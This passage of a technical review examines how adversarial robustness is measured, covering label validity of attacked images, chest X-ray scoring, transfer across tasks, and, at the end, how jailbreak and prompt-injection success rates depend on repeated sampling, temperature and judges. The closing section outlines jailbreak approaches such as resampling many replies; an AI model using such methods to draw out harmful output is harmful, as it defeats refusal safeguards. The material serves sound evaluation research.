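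| No defence | 0% | 33% | 0% | 80% |
| PGD training, ℓ∞ | 92% | 0% | 0% | 56% |
| Binary-ABS | 77% | 0% | 63% | 47% |
| ABS | 8% | 14% | 43% | 58% |
| Sparse defence | 8% | 19% | 45% | 38% |
| PGD training, ℓ2 | 1% | 5% | 40% | 27% |

Under ℓ∞, the two models with the highest robust accuracy never agreed with people on the changed digits, while the undefended network agreed on a third of them. This is because robust accuracy gives a model full credit for answering "3" throughout the budget, even if the budget includes a change that turns the 3 into a 5, which the model then gets wrong.

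Certified accuracy has the same weakness. One MNIST network is certified to be at least 87% accurate at a budget of 0.4. On the 100 automatically altered digits, it matched the original label on 96% but the label people gave the altered image on only 63%. On the 50 digits altered by hand, it agreed with people on 12%. The proof is correct, but it guarantees that the network keeps predicting the original label, which no longer fits many of the altered images.

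### People's accuracy on attacked CIFAR-10 images

The standard CIFAR-10 budget of 8/255 looks much less likely to change an image's correct label than the large budgets used on MNIST. Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues (2024) tested this in *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies*, using their own WideResNet-94-16, which leads RobustBench with a robust accuracy of 73.71%. AutoAttack fooled this network on 2,629 of the 10,000 test images. Three members of the research team and the language model GPT-4 labelled the altered versions of those images and rated their confidence as high or low.

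Bartoldson and colleagues counted an image as valid if at least two of the four people gave it the original label, or if one person did so with high confidence. By this rule, 727 images were invalid. In 39% of these, the network and most of the people chose the same wrong label, so the attack had apparently made the image look like a different object. The rest showed no clear object.

The people were right on about 64% of the 2,629 altered images. Assuming they would also have been right on all 7,371 images that the network classified correctly under attack, their average score would be 90.46%. Bartoldson and colleagues had separately fitted curves that predict robust accuracy from model size and training data, which also level off at about 90%. The match is suggestive, but the curves extrapolate far beyond any network trained so far.

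The highest meaningful score at this budget is therefore probably above 90% but well below 100%. A model that got every valid image right and every invalid one wrong would score 92.7%. It could score much higher only by giving labels that people can no longer see in the images.

That ceiling is approximate. It relies on only three raters, all from one team, who also misclassified more than a tenth of the unaltered versions, so the attack did not cause all their errors. Nobody checked whether some of the 7,371 other images also have label-changing alterations within the budget. The ceiling also depends on the network. Bartoldson and colleagues cite earlier work in which attacks on robust networks produced images that fooled people more easily. Invalid images make up 28% of their network's errors under attack, and that share may well be smaller for weaker networks.

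### Two proposed repairs

Bartoldson and colleagues propose removing the invalid images from the test. Their network then scores 7,371 out of 9,273, or 79.49%, and people average 96.46%. This gives a better idea of how far the network is from human performance, but it would be unfair to use the same list of exclusions for other models. Their network got all 727 excluded images wrong, so it loses no correct answers when they are removed. If another model scored 74% on the full test and withstood the attack on 200 of those images, its score would become 7,200 out of 9,273, or 77.6%, and it would fall from first place to second. A fair list would have to include the invalid images from attacks on every model in the comparison.

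The other fix, sometimes called genuine adversarial accuracy, limits the attack to changes that should keep the original label. Kim, Parviainen and Malde (2020), in *Measuring Adversarial Robustness Using a Voronoi-Epsilon Adversary*, give a version that needs no human raters. The altered image must lie within the budget and be closer to its original than to any other image in the dataset.

Suppose a dataset has two points, (1, 1) in class A and (2, 1) in class B, and the attack has a budget of 1. Each point can be altered into the other, so a classifier that gets both right has a robust accuracy of zero, while one that answers "A" everywhere scores 50%. The restricted attack can't move either point across the line halfway between them, so a classifier with its boundary on that line scores 100%.

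Kim and colleagues prove that, with an unlimited budget, the highest-scoring classifier on the given data copies the label of the nearest data point. This reveals a weakness of the repair, which assumes that the nearest image has the correct label. A 3 turned into a 5 by changing 20 pixels will probably still be closer to the original 3 than to any other image, so the attack would be allowed and "3" would count as correct. The repair would also change almost nothing on CIFAR-10 at 8/255, and nearly all the images that Bartoldson and colleagues judged invalid would stay in the test. Even the closest images of different classes are more than 50/255 apart, so an alteration of at most 8/255 can't reach the halfway point between them.

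### Uncertain labels and the number of classes

Some labels are doubtful before any attack. Zhang and Evans (2021), in *Understanding Intrinsic Robustness Using Label Uncertainty*, measured this with CIFAR-10H, which records the labels that many people gave to each CIFAR-10 test image. If η_j is the share of people who chose label j and y is the dataset's label, the image's label uncertainty is

$$1-\eta_y+\max_{j\neq y}\eta_j$$

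If 60% of people see a cat, 30% see a dog and the dataset's label is "cat", the uncertainty is 1 − 0.6 + 0.3 = 0.7. A value of 0 means everyone agrees with the dataset, and a value above 1 means another label was more popular.

Zhang and Evans found that the images leading models misclassify have much higher label uncertainty than randomly chosen images, and that label uncertainty strongly affects both clean and robust accuracy. They estimated the highest robustness that any classifier with similar errors could reach, and their limits were much lower than those from methods that ignore labels. But these limits hold only if future classifiers keep making errors on uncertain images, so a better kind of classifier might exceed them.

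A few wrong labels can change the order of two models with close scores. If one model predicts an image's wrong dataset label and the other predicts the true one, correcting the label moves the lead by two images. The top two ImageNet models on RobustBench's 2025 list are about six images apart, so four such labels could be enough to reverse their order.

The number of classes also affects robustness. *Verifying the Causes of Adversarial Examples* (2020) reports that classifiers became less robust to FGSM as the number of classes grew, even with the training set fixed at 10,000 images. *Towards Understanding Adversarial Examples Systematically* (2019) reports the same pattern for networks with standard training on MNIST, CIFAR-10 and SVHN, a set of house-number photographs.

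*Robustness from Simple Classifiers* (2020) trained CIFAR-10 networks with different numbers of labels, then tested them all on separating one class from the other nine. Some networks learned all ten labels, while others learned fewer, with the remaining classes merged into "other". Over 20 random orders of the classes, going from ten labels to six helped little, but going to four or two made the networks significantly more robust. For every network, an attack succeeded only if it moved an image into or out of the chosen class, so the gain must have come from coarser training labels rather than more lenient scoring.

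How errors are scored can matter too, because attacks mostly make models confuse similar classes. CIFAR-10 has six animal classes and four vehicle classes. *Clustering Effect of (Linearized) Adversarial Robust Models* (2021) attacked an adversarially trained network towards each wrong label. Making the network mistake one animal for another was much easier than making it mistake an animal for a vehicle or a vehicle for an animal. Success rates for attacks between these two groups could fall to almost zero. Ordinary robust accuracy therefore greatly understates this network's robustness for a user who only needs to tell animals from vehicles.

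It could also put two models in the wrong order for that user:

| Outcome under attack | Model P | Model Q |
|---|---|---|
| Correct class | 50% | 55% |
| Wrong class, right group | 45% | 25% |
| Wrong group | 5% | 20% |

Q wins if predictions must match the exact class, but P wins by 95% to 80% if they only need to match the group. The evaluator would have to attack both models again to confirm this, because an attack designed to produce any wrong class may stop before it produces a wrong group. CIFAR-100 would suit this test because its 100 classes already form 20 groups of five, as *Analysis and Applications of Class-wise Robustness in Adversarial Training* (2021) notes. None of these studies compares how several defences rank under fine and coarse labels.

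### Whether fixed labels affect all models alike

Defenders of the standard test can reply that every model on a leaderboard is scored against the same labels, so labels that are too strict lower all scores by about the same amount and don't change the ranking. Zhang and Evans's results support this for original images with doubtful labels, since leading models tend to fail on the same kind of image.

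Attacks can produce invalid images, whose true label has changed, and these could affect which model wins. Every model starts with the same test images, but the attack alters them differently for each model and may produce more invalid images for one than for another. The top network on the CIFAR-10 leaderboard leads its MeanSparse version by 0.61 points, or 61 images. Bartoldson and colleagues found 727 invalid images for the top network alone, so a modest difference in the number of invalid images between the two networks could decide their order. Whether it does is unknown, because they didn't label attacked images for any other network.

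The MNIST results come closer to showing a change in ranking, but they don't establish one. The undefended network matches human labels on the changed digits more often than any defended network does. But a score based on true labels also counts errors under ordinary attacks, which reduce the undefended network's accuracy to 0%. The network with ℓ∞ PGD training was wrong on all the changed digits, at least 21 of the 100, so its true-label score on that sample is at most 79% instead of 92%, which may still be far above the undefended network's score.

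The choice of labels more plausibly changes the winner between ABS and the sparse defence. Under ℓ0, the sparse defence scores 45% on the original labels and ABS scores 43%, but ABS agrees with people 58% of the time and the sparse defence only 38%. ABS might win if the evaluator scored each digit on both tests together, but Tramèr and colleagues report the two results separately.

### Chest X-rays

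The assumption of a single correct label fails more clearly for medical images. A chest X-ray can show several diseases at once, and radiologists may disagree about them. Labels in CheXpert, a large collection of chest X-rays, can be "positive", "negative" or "uncertain". *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness of Chest X-ray Classification* (Ghamizi, Cordy and colleagues, 2022) therefore proposes k-robust accuracy, which is the share of the k most probable diseases according to the labels that are also among the model's top k after the attack. If two of the model's top three diseases are also among the top three in the labels, the image scores 2/3.

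Six networks with the same design but different training data were attacked with 25 steps of PGD at 1/255 on images from the NIH collection.

| Training data | k = 1 | k = 3 |
|---|---|---|
| NIH | 13.8% | 21.4% |
| PadChest | 8.3% | 34.9% |
| MIMIC | 8.2% | 27.9% |
| RSNA | 8.1% | 21.2% |
| NIH, CheXpert and PadChest combined | 4.8% | 32.1% |
| CheXpert | 1.6% | 6.3% |

Here the order does change. When the top three diseases count instead of only the top one, the NIH network falls from first to fourth and the combined-data network rises from fifth to second. A hospital that wants a single diagnosis would therefore choose a different network than a hospital that wants a shortlist for a radiologist.

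Errors also differ in how much harm they do. Ghamizi and colleagues designed a second attack that pushes the network towards predicting diseases that rarely occur with the one it first predicted. In one version of this attack, the RSNA network was the most robust of the six when measured by the squared error of its output, but the least robust when measured by its top predicted disease, with a score of 0%.

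These reversals are weaker evidence about robustness than they seem. None of the six networks is described as adversarially trained, and the attack was probably poor. At k = 1, average robust accuracy rose from 3.8% to 8.1% as the budget grew, but exact robust accuracy cannot rise with the budget. Ghamizi and colleagues suspect that 25 steps were too few.

Much of the ranking may also have existed before the attack. On transferred attacks, which use images altered to fool a different network, the network with combined data scored between 2.3% and 2.5% at k = 1 whichever network the images came from. It scored 4.8% when attacked directly. The similarity of the transferred scores suggests that those alterations had almost no effect and that the network's clean score was already about 2.4%. If so, the change of order mostly reflects which diseases the networks list first on unaltered X-rays.

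The measure is also not fully defined at k = 3. Many X-rays show only one or two diseases, so the list of three "true" diseases has to include some that the patient doesn't have, and the definition doesn't specify how to choose them.

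## Does robustness on one task predict robustness on another?

Developers choosing a shared encoder often have robust accuracy figures only for ImageNet or CIFAR, but plan to use the encoder for a different task. These figures help them choose only if an encoder that is more robust than another on one task is usually more robust on other tasks too.

### Two bounds on a downstream task's loss

Nern, Georgi and colleagues (2022), in *On Transfer of Adversarial Robustness from Pretraining to Downstream Tasks*, analyse linear probes. Let g be the encoder and W the probe's weights, with one row W_j for each label j, so that label j gets the score f_j(x) = W_j · g(x). For any n labelled images, they prove that

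$$\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^{n}\max_{\|\delta\|\le\varepsilon}\big[\ell(f(x_i+\delta),y_i)-\ell(f(x_i),y_i)\big]\;\le\;C\,L(W)\,\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^{n}\max_{\|\delta\|\le\varepsilon}\|g(x_i+\delta)-g(x_i)\|_2$$

The left-hand side is the average rise in the probe's loss ℓ under attack. On the right, C limits how fast the loss can change with the scores, and equals 2 for the cross-entropy loss. L(W) is the length of the longest row of W, which limits how much the probe can amplify a change in the features. The remaining factor is the adversarial sensitivity score, which is the farthest an attack can move an image's representation, averaged over the images, and can be computed without labels. A version of the bound for unseen images from the same source adds an error term that shrinks as n grows.

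A second theorem concerns single images. The probe's answer y cannot change if

$$\max_{\|\delta\|\le\varepsilon}\|g(x+\delta)-g(x)\|_2\;\le\;\min_{j\neq y}\frac{f_y(x)-f_j(x)}{\|W_y-W_j\|_2}$$

The right-hand side is the distance from the image's representation to the probe's nearest decision boundary. If no allowed alteration can move the representation that far, none can change the probe's answer.

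Both results assume that the representation moves in the most harmful direction, and they are loose when it doesn't. An image whose representation moves far but parallel to the boundary fails the second test, although its label never changes. For one CIFAR-10 probe, the first bound allows the loss to rise by 2 × 4.4 × 0.98 = 8.6, but the attack raised it by only 0.74. Only 13.4% of the images passed the second test, while 42.2% withstood the attack. Nern and colleagues also estimated the largest shift with 20 steps of PGD, which can underestimate it, so passing the test doesn't prove that an image is robust.

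*Task-Agnostic Robust Representation Learning* gives a related bound for encoders that turn each image into a probability distribution p(z|x) over representations z, instead of a single point:

$$\text{loss under attack}\;\le\;\text{clean training loss}+\frac{M}{\sqrt2}\sqrt{\mathbb{E}_x\Big[\max_{x'}\mathrm{KL}\big(p(z|x)\,\|\,p(z|x')\big)\Big]}$$

M is the highest loss the classifier can have on any image, x′ is an altered version of x, and the KL divergence measures how different the two distributions are. The bound applies to non-linear classifiers as well as linear probes. But once the average KL divergence reaches 2, the last term equals M and the bound provides no new information.

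The paper uses KL divergence because, unlike plain distance, it doesn't change when an encoder's features are rescaled. Halving every feature halves the sensitivity score from Nern and colleagues, but a probe with doubled weights then gives exactly the same answers. L(W) doubles, so their bound stays the same, but the sensitivity score alone can't be compared between encoders.

Both bounds are upper limits, so neither can establish which of two encoders is more robust. The KL bound also assumes that all tasks draw their images from the same distribution and differ only in their labels, but in practice the images usually change too.

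### One encoder, three scores

Nern and colleagues took two adversarially trained encoders from RobustBench, one trained on CIFAR-100 and the other on ImageNet. They trained linear probes on each encoder for CIFAR-10, Fashion-MNIST and Intel Image, a set of photographs of six kinds of scene.

| Task | CIFAR-100 encoder, clean | Robust at 8/255 | ImageNet encoder, clean | Robust at 1/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
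| CIFAR-10 | 70.9% | 42.2% | 92% | 16% |
| Fashion-MNIST | 84% | 56.2% | 87% | 0% |
| Intel Image | 78.5% | 56.8% | 91.2% | 85.3% |

The CIFAR-100 encoder's robust accuracy varies by 14.6 points between tasks, even with the same weights, budget and attack. Quoting 42.2% as "the encoder's robustness" would therefore be misleading for the other two tasks. Differences in clean accuracy explain part of the spread, but the share of correct answers that survive the attack also varies, from 60% on CIFAR-10 to 72% on Intel Image. Guessing also succeeds more often on Intel Image because it has only six labels.

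The table doesn't allow a valid comparison between the two encoders, although the CIFAR-100 encoder is ahead on two tasks and the ImageNet encoder is ahead on Intel Image. The budgets differ by a factor of eight, and the ImageNet encoder receives images enlarged to 256 × 256 pixels, which apparently gives the attacker many more pixels to alter.

Image size can matter more than the task. With the ImageNet encoder, enlarging CIFAR-10 images to 128 × 128 pixels instead of 256 × 256 raised robust accuracy from 16% to 57% and lowered clean accuracy from 92% to 86%. At 64 × 64, robust accuracy was 48%. A paper that reports only the encoder, the dataset and the perturbation limit of 1/255 therefore omits a setting that changed robust accuracy by as much as 41 percentage points.

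The sensitivity score partly predicted the ImageNet encoder's failures. It was 1.27 on ImageNet, 2.75 on Intel Image, 15.7 on CIFAR-10 and 53.2 on Fashion-MNIST, and robust accuracy on the three new tasks fell in that order. The score was less reliable for smaller differences. For the CIFAR-100 encoder, it was twice as high on Fashion-MNIST as on Intel Image, yet the robust accuracies were almost equal.

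Robustness also depends on how the developer adapts the encoder. Fine-tuning the whole CIFAR-100 network on CIFAR-10, instead of training only a probe, cut robust accuracy from 42.2% to 3.9%. But fine-tuning the ImageNet network raised robust accuracy on Fashion-MNIST from 0% to 63.5%. Nern and colleagues found no relation between probe results and fine-tuning results.

### Changing only the images or only the question

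Moving from CIFAR-10 to Intel Image changes both the pictures and the labels. Two studies tried to separate these effects.

In *On the Sensitivity of Adversarial Robustness to Input Data Distributions* (2019), Ding, Lui and colleagues altered whole datasets while keeping their content recognisable. For each version, they trained a network from scratch with PGD adversarial training and attacked it on that same version. Increasing the saturation of CIFAR-10, which pushes colour values towards the extremes, raised robust accuracy at 8/255 from 43.2% to 79.7%, while clean accuracy fell only from 85.4% to 80.0%. Reducing saturation below its original level lowered robust accuracy to 33.0%. Smoothing the edges of MNIST digits also made robustness much harder to achieve, as did some exposure changes on CIFAR-10.

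A network with ordinary training had almost the same clean accuracy on most of these versions, so the classification task had not become much easier or harder. One likely reason robustness changed is that saturation increases the differences between images while the budget stays at 8/255, which makes the attacker's changes smaller relative to the contrast in the picture. Ding and colleagues used one training method throughout, so their results show that scores from different datasets aren't comparable, but not that a different method would score best.

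Kunhardt, Deza and Poggio (2021), in *The Effects of Image Distribution and Task on Adversarial Robustness*, kept the images the same and changed the question. They blended each CIFAR-10 picture half and half with an MNIST digit, then trained some networks to name the digit and others to name the object. Their measure is the area under the robustness–perturbation curve, divided by clean accuracy and by the width of the range of budgets:

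$$R=\frac{1}{A(\varepsilon_0)\,(\varepsilon_1-\varepsilon_0)}\int_{\varepsilon_0}^{\varepsilon_1}A(\varepsilon)\,d\varepsilon$$

A(ε) is accuracy at attack budget ε, which here ranges from 0 to 0.3. R is the average of A(ε) over this range divided by clean accuracy. A network with 80% clean accuracy that averages 20% over the range gets R = 0.25, and a network that the attack never affects gets R = 1. Dividing by clean accuracy stops networks from looking more robust on an easy task merely because their accuracy starts higher. The table gives averages over 20 networks of each design.

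| Images | Question | ResNet50 | Fully connected network |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | digit | 0.572 | 0.313 |
| Blended | digit | 0.296 | 0.150 |
| CIFAR-10 | object | 0.139 | 0.034 |
| Blended | object | 0.084 | 0.023 |

On the blended images, ResNet50 scored 3.5 times as high when naming digits as when naming objects. Blending lowered the scores on both tasks, so the images matter too. But ResNet50 scored higher than the fully connected network in every row, so large differences between tasks need not change which model scores higher. The evidence is limited because none of these networks had adversarial training and Kunhardt and colleagues attacked them only with FGSM.

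### Attacks aimed at one task or at the encoder

When several tasks share an encoder, the evaluator must also choose which task to attack. Pulfer, Belousov and colleagues (2025) tested this choice in *Task-Agnostic Attacks Against Vision Foundation Models*, using Meta's encoder DINOv2. They trained two small models on the frozen encoder's output, one to classify pictures and one to segment them (label every pixel). The usual segmentation score, mean intersection over union (mIoU), is the overlap between the predicted and true regions divided by the total area they cover, averaged over classes.

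Besides attacking each task directly, they attacked the encoder alone by making an image's features as dissimilar as possible from the original ones. DINOv2 produces features for each patch of the image as well as for the whole, and the most effective version targeted the patch features. All attacks used 50 steps and changed colour values by about 2.5 levels (root mean square). These are the results for the smallest DINOv2 model:

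| Attack aimed at | Classification accuracy | Segmentation mIoU |
|---|---|---|
| No attack | 96.3% | 81.4% |
| Classification | 0.0% | 19.8% |
| Segmentation | 40.6% | 9.2% |
| Patch features | 0.1% | 11.6% |

Reusing the images from the segmentation attack to test classification would give 40.6% robust accuracy, although the true figure is zero. Reused images are a weak attack, so an evaluation across tasks should attack each task directly. Attacking the features was nearly as damaging as attacking the task being tested. On a larger DINOv2 model, the feature attack reduced segmentation performance slightly more than the segmentation attack did (to 7.5% rather than 8.9%), so the segmentation attack had not found the worst case.

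DINOv2 had no adversarial training, and the same kind of attack ruined its image retrieval. The attack also severely damaged captions and answers from PaliGemma, which combines a different image encoder with a language model. A fragile encoder therefore seems to be fragile on almost every task, but we can't use these results to rank robust encoders.

### Encoders that change places

*Adversarial Robustness of Discriminative Self-Supervised Learning in Vision* (Çağatan, Tal and Gürsoy, 2025) gives the broadest comparison between tasks. It tests eight frozen ResNet50 encoders, seven of them trained without labels, on ImageNet, other classification datasets, segmentation and detecting people in photographs. The scores below are averages under attack, measured as accuracy for the two classification columns, mIoU for segmentation and mean average precision for detection.

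| Encoder | ImageNet | Other classification | Segmentation | Detection |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MOCOv3 | 40.5 | 40.3 | 19.9 | 18.5 |
| BYOL | 38.9 | 36.6 | 19.0 | 17.3 |
| VICReg | 37.0 | 37.7 | 20.5 | 14.0 |
| Barlow Twins | 36.5 | 37.8 | 20.5 | 21.9 |
| Supervised | 34.5 | 31.2 | 16.5 | 18.0 |
| DINO | 34.2 | 35.6 | 18.9 | 22.0 |
| SwAV | 32.6 | 32.4 | 19.2 | 20.5 |
| SimCLR | 32.1 | 33.0 | 19.3 | 13.1 |

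VICReg is third on ImageNet, joint first on segmentation and seventh on detection. DINO is sixth on ImageNet and first on detection. The rank correlation with the ImageNet column is 0.74 for other classification tasks, 0.30 for segmentation and −0.02 for detection. On these figures, ImageNet robustness predicts robustness on other classification tasks fairly well but does not predict robustness on detection.

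The segmentation result means little because seven of the eight encoders are within 1.6 points of each other. The detection scores are more spread out, but the attacks on the detector differ from those on the classifiers, so some of the changes in ranking may come from the attack instead of the task. Detection and segmentation also need large extra networks on top of the encoder, which Çağatan and colleagues suspect can override the encoder's robustness. None of the encoders had adversarial training, so the table is a poor guide to how leading robust encoders would rank.

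*Investigating Adversarial Robustness of Multi-modal Large Language Models* (Malik, Naseer and Khan, 2026) compares adversarially trained encoders by putting each one into LLaVA, which connects an image encoder to a language model to describe pictures and answer questions about them. FARE and Sim-CLIP are versions of CLIP fine-tuned on attacked ImageNet images to keep their features close to CLIP's original ones. AdvXL-H was trained on attacked image–text pairs from the web and then on attacked ImageNet images.

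The table gives scores at 8/255 under a strong attack, which tries several reference answers and then attacks the surviving images again at higher numerical precision. The caption scores use CIDEr, which measures agreement with human-written captions and can exceed 100, and the question scores are accuracies in per cent.

| Dataset | Plain CLIP | FARE | Sim-CLIP | AdvXL-H |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| COCO (captions) | 1.63 | 17.91 | 14.96 | 43.90 |
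| Flickr30k (captions) | 0.54 | 8.15 | 7.39 | 21.95 |
| OKVQA (questions) | 0 | 8.08 | 12.80 | 23.04 |
| VQAv2 (questions) | 0 | 19.12 | 21.76 | 30.32 |
| TextVQA (questions) | 0 | 5.66 | 4.74 | 8.12 |
| VizWiz (questions) | 0 | 23.91 | 13.15 | 23.65 |

FARE beats Sim-CLIP on four datasets and loses on OKVQA and VQAv2. Each dataset contributes only 500 images, so the 2.6-point gap on VQAv2 could easily be chance. FARE's lead on VizWiz and Sim-CLIP's lead on OKVQA are both more than twice their approximate standard errors. These two results are the best evidence here that the ranking of two robust encoders can reverse between tasks, and both tasks are question answering.

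Even this reversal depends on the attack. Under a single run of APGD at the same budget, FARE and Sim-CLIP scored about the same on OKVQA (22.92% and 22.96%). Under the same weaker attack, AdvXL-H scored far higher than FARE on captions (an average of 54.7 against 39.0) but about the same on questions (25.8% and 25.9%). Under the stronger attack, AdvXL-H also scored higher on questions (21.3% against 14.2%). A weak attack can therefore create or hide a difference between tasks.

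For models that take both images and text, a task may also expose a different part of the model to attack. In *Robustness in Both Domains*, Abad Rocamora, Schlarmann and colleagues (2025) made CLIP's image encoder, its text encoder, or both robust. They tested classification of ImageNet images altered at 2/255 and of AG-News articles with one character altered.

| Robust part of CLIP ViT-L/14 | ImageNet under attack | AG-News under attack |
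|---|---|---|
| Neither | 0.0% | 44.7% |
| Image encoder | 47.6% | 44.5% |
| Text encoder | 0.0% | 60.1% |
| Both | 46.0% | 63.2% |

Which of the two half-robust models does better depends on the task, as expected when the attacker alters images in one task and text in the other. Comparing model sizes is more informative. When both encoders are robust, the larger ViT-H/14 has 0.3 points more robust accuracy than ViT-L/14 on ImageNet but 9.9 points less on AG-News. ViT-L/14 also has 5.7 points more clean accuracy on AG-News, so more than half of the 9.9-point gap may have existed before the attack.

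### The case that a robust encoder helps everywhere

Supporters of a single robustness score can still argue that it works well enough. FARE, Sim-CLIP and AdvXL-H beat plain CLIP on every dataset in the LLaVA comparison. Large leads also tended to carry over from one task to another. AdvXLCLIP-L, which learned from attacked image–text pairs without the later ImageNet stage, is the same size as FARE but averaged 41.6 on captions to FARE's 13.0, and 25.9% on questions to FARE's 14.2%.

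Abad Rocamora and colleagues also found benefits beyond classification. When they altered two characters in a search query, the fully robust ViT-L/14 still ranked the right image first for 40.2% of queries, compared with 30.7% for ordinary CLIP. On unaltered queries, the two models performed almost equally well. *Zero-Sacrifice Persistent-Robustness Adversarial Defense for Pre-Trained Encoders* also reports that its defence improved image retrieval, with and without an attack. It includes no tests of detection or segmentation, the tasks for which ImageNet scores were least predictive in the comparison of eight encoders.

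Inside LLaVA, a ViT-B/16 adversarially trained only on ImageNet kept nearly the same share of its clean performance under attack as FARE did. It kept 13% of its clean caption score and 28% of its clean accuracy on questions, while FARE kept 15% and 29%. Its scores under attack were lower than FARE's, averaging 7.3 on captions and 10.1% on questions, mostly because it was already much worse without an attack. Malik and colleagues conclude from these results that robustness learned from images alone does not transfer to tasks that combine images and language, but the lower scores are weak evidence for this because they mostly reflect a less useful encoder.

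Training for one task can reduce robustness on others. AdvXL-H had an ImageNet training stage that AdvXLCLIP-H did not, and it scored lower under attack on COCO (43.9 vs. 57.2), OKVQA (23.0% vs. 26.9%) and TextVQA (8.1% vs. 17.8%). If that stage raises robust accuracy on ImageNet, as its purpose suggests, choosing between the two encoders by ImageNet robust accuracy would mean picking the one that is less robust on these three benchmarks.

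### Evidence that would decide it

Most of the evidence for a single score comes from comparing robust encoders with fragile ones, or encoders trained on vastly different amounts of data, while the evidence against it comes from comparing more similar encoders. A single score could work for the first kind of comparison and fail for the second, which is the kind that matters to a developer choosing between two good candidates.

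A decisive test would compare ten or more adversarially trained encoders of similar size, produced by different methods. The evaluators would attack every task directly, using equally thorough attacks, the same perturbation budget and the same image size. They would train the networks added for each task several times, to distinguish random variation in training from differences between encoders, and would also report clean scores. One task's score would be enough to choose an encoder if the ranking stayed the same across tasks except for near ties, but not if clear leads reversed. Even a stable ranking would not make it possible to predict an encoder's accuracy on one task from its score on another.

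How much a developer loses by choosing the wrong encoder matters as well as the rank correlation. In the comparison of eight undefended encoders, MOCOv3 led on ImageNet. A developer who chose it for that reason would have lost only 0.6 points on segmentation compared with the best encoder, but 3.5 points on detection, where the best score was 22.0. A developer who chose FARE over Sim-CLIP for its captioning scores would have lost 4.7 points on OKVQA, more than a third of Sim-CLIP's score.

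## The same dispute over attack success rates for language models

Developers train chatbots to refuse harmful requests. A jailbreak is a prompting method that gets a model to comply anyway. Researchers compare jailbreaks, and the models they target, by attack success rate, which is usually the share of harmful requests for which the attack got at least one reply that a judge counted as harmful. The judge may be a person, a list of keywords or another model.

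Attack success rates for language models depend on the same three choices as robust accuracy, in different forms. The attack is a way of prompting, together with the number of tries and the model's settings. A judge's verdict replaces the label, and the task is a set of harmful requests. Measured robust accuracy is an upper bound on true robust accuracy, but a measured attack success rate can be too low or, because a judge can mistake a harmless reply for a harmful one, too high.

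### Estimates and the quantities they estimate

Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2025), in *Comparison requires valid measurement*, treat an attack success rate as an estimate. A study may test 100 requests, but the claim that one model is safer than another also covers requests and replies that nobody tested. The true quantity behind the estimate, which statisticians call the estimand, is here the probability that an attack succeeds. To define it, a researcher has to specify three things:

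- the success criterion, which states exactly which replies count as undesirable;
- the distribution of requests that the claim is about;
- the conditions, such as the attacker's access to the model and the number of tries.

The judge is only a stand-in for the success criterion, and the test set is only a sample of the requests.

Two attack success rates can be compared if they meet two conditions, conceptual coherence and measurement validity. Conceptual coherence requires that the quantities the rates are meant to measure are worth comparing. A medical trial that compared two-year survival on a new drug with three-year survival on the old one would fail this condition, however many patients it had. Measurement validity requires that each rate accurately measures its own quantity. Using the same procedure for both models doesn't guarantee this, because the judge that decides whether an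 attack succeeded may make more mistakes on one model's replies than on the other's.

### One reply against the best of 392

A 2023 paper introduced Generation Exploitation, an attack that leaves the request unchanged and varies the model's generation settings. On a chat version of Llama 2, the paper reported a success rate of 0.89, compared with 0.31 for GCG, an older attack that searches for text to add to the request. The evaluators collected only one reply per request for GCG, but for the new attack they collected 392 (8 under each of 49 settings), and a scoring model chose the most promising one for the judge.

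Let p be the probability that one reply to a given request succeeds. If replies are independent, the success rates for one reply and for the best of K replies are

$$\alpha_1=\mathbb{E}[p],\qquad \alpha_K=\mathbb{E}\big[1-(1-p)^K\big]$$

where 𝔼 is the average over requests. A request that succeeds only 1% of the time will succeed at least once in 392 tries with probability 1 − 0.99³⁹² = 0.98. The figures 0.89 and 0.31 therefore estimate different quantities, and Chouldechova and colleagues conclude that they don't show which attack is more effective. They suggest giving GCG credit if any of 392 prompts from its search succeeds.

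Scoring the best of 392 replies is reasonable if attackers can resend a request as often as they like, but it can rank models differently from scoring a single reply. Suppose model A always complies with 20% of the requests and never with the rest, while model B complies with every request 5% of the time. With one reply per request, A's attack success rate is 20% and B's is 5%. With the best of 49 replies, A's rate is still 20%, but B's is 1 − 0.95⁴⁹, or 92%.

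Chouldechova and colleagues found a similar effect when they repeated the Generation Exploitation experiment with 49 replies per request under each setting. On the larger of two Llama 2 chat models, the single-reply success rate stayed near 0.2 except at the highest temperatures (temperature controls how random the replies are), while the best-of-49 rate rose with temperature. Higher temperatures made many requests less likely to succeed, but they also gave a small chance of success to requests that had almost never succeeded before. With 49 tries, even a small chance per reply makes at least one success likely.

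They then sent 160 requests, without any jailbreak, to the smaller Llama 2 chat model 50 times each at a high temperature. Counting the best of the 50 tries for each request, the success rate was 0.83. An earlier study had tested 17 jailbreaks on the same requests. The most successful one on this model reached 0.88, also counting the best of about 50 tries, and most others stayed below 0.6. That study used a different judge, so the figures aren't strictly comparable. The 0.83 may also include false successes, since it depends on an automated judge and very random replies are often incoherent.

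Nguyen, Menon and colleagues (2026), in *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks*, ran a similar test with three judges. The first, a keyword judge, counts any reply without a listed refusal phrase as a success. The second is a classifier trained on human preferences, and the third is the language model Qwen3 following a published scoring guide called StrongREJECT. When Llama 2 answered 50 plain requests once each, the success rate was zero under all three judges. When it answered each request 100 times, the rates were 100%, 80% and 50%, respectively. An informal check by hand gave about 42%. Many requests that the model refused once did therefore eventually get a harmful answer, but the keyword judge greatly exaggerated how many.

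The order of two jailbreaks also reversed on another model, Vicuna, when the number of allowed replies changed. A method that repeatedly rewrites the request scored 64% with up to 25 replies, while one based on a fictional story scored 32% with one reply. With up to five replies each, the story method scored 66% and the rewriting method 16%. The rewriting method also ran only one search in the second test, down from five separate searches in the first, so the number of replies may not explain the whole reversal.

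The success rate for one attempt isn't enough to work out the rate for many. The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals* reports results from the security firm Gray Swan for prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in material that the model reads. Attacks on Opus 4.5, now an older model, succeeded 4.7% of the time with one attempt, 33.6% with ten and 63% with 100. If every attempt had the same independent 4.7% chance, the rates would be 38% with ten attempts and 99% with 100. The measured rates are lower, so some cases must be much harder to attack than others, and two models may differ in how many hard cases they have.

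A curve of attack success against the number of attempts would show this, much as a robustness–perturbation curve does for images. VentureBeat, a technology news site, found that Anthropic had published such figures for Opus 4.6, but OpenAI and Google had not for GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3.

### How a judge's errors bias a comparison

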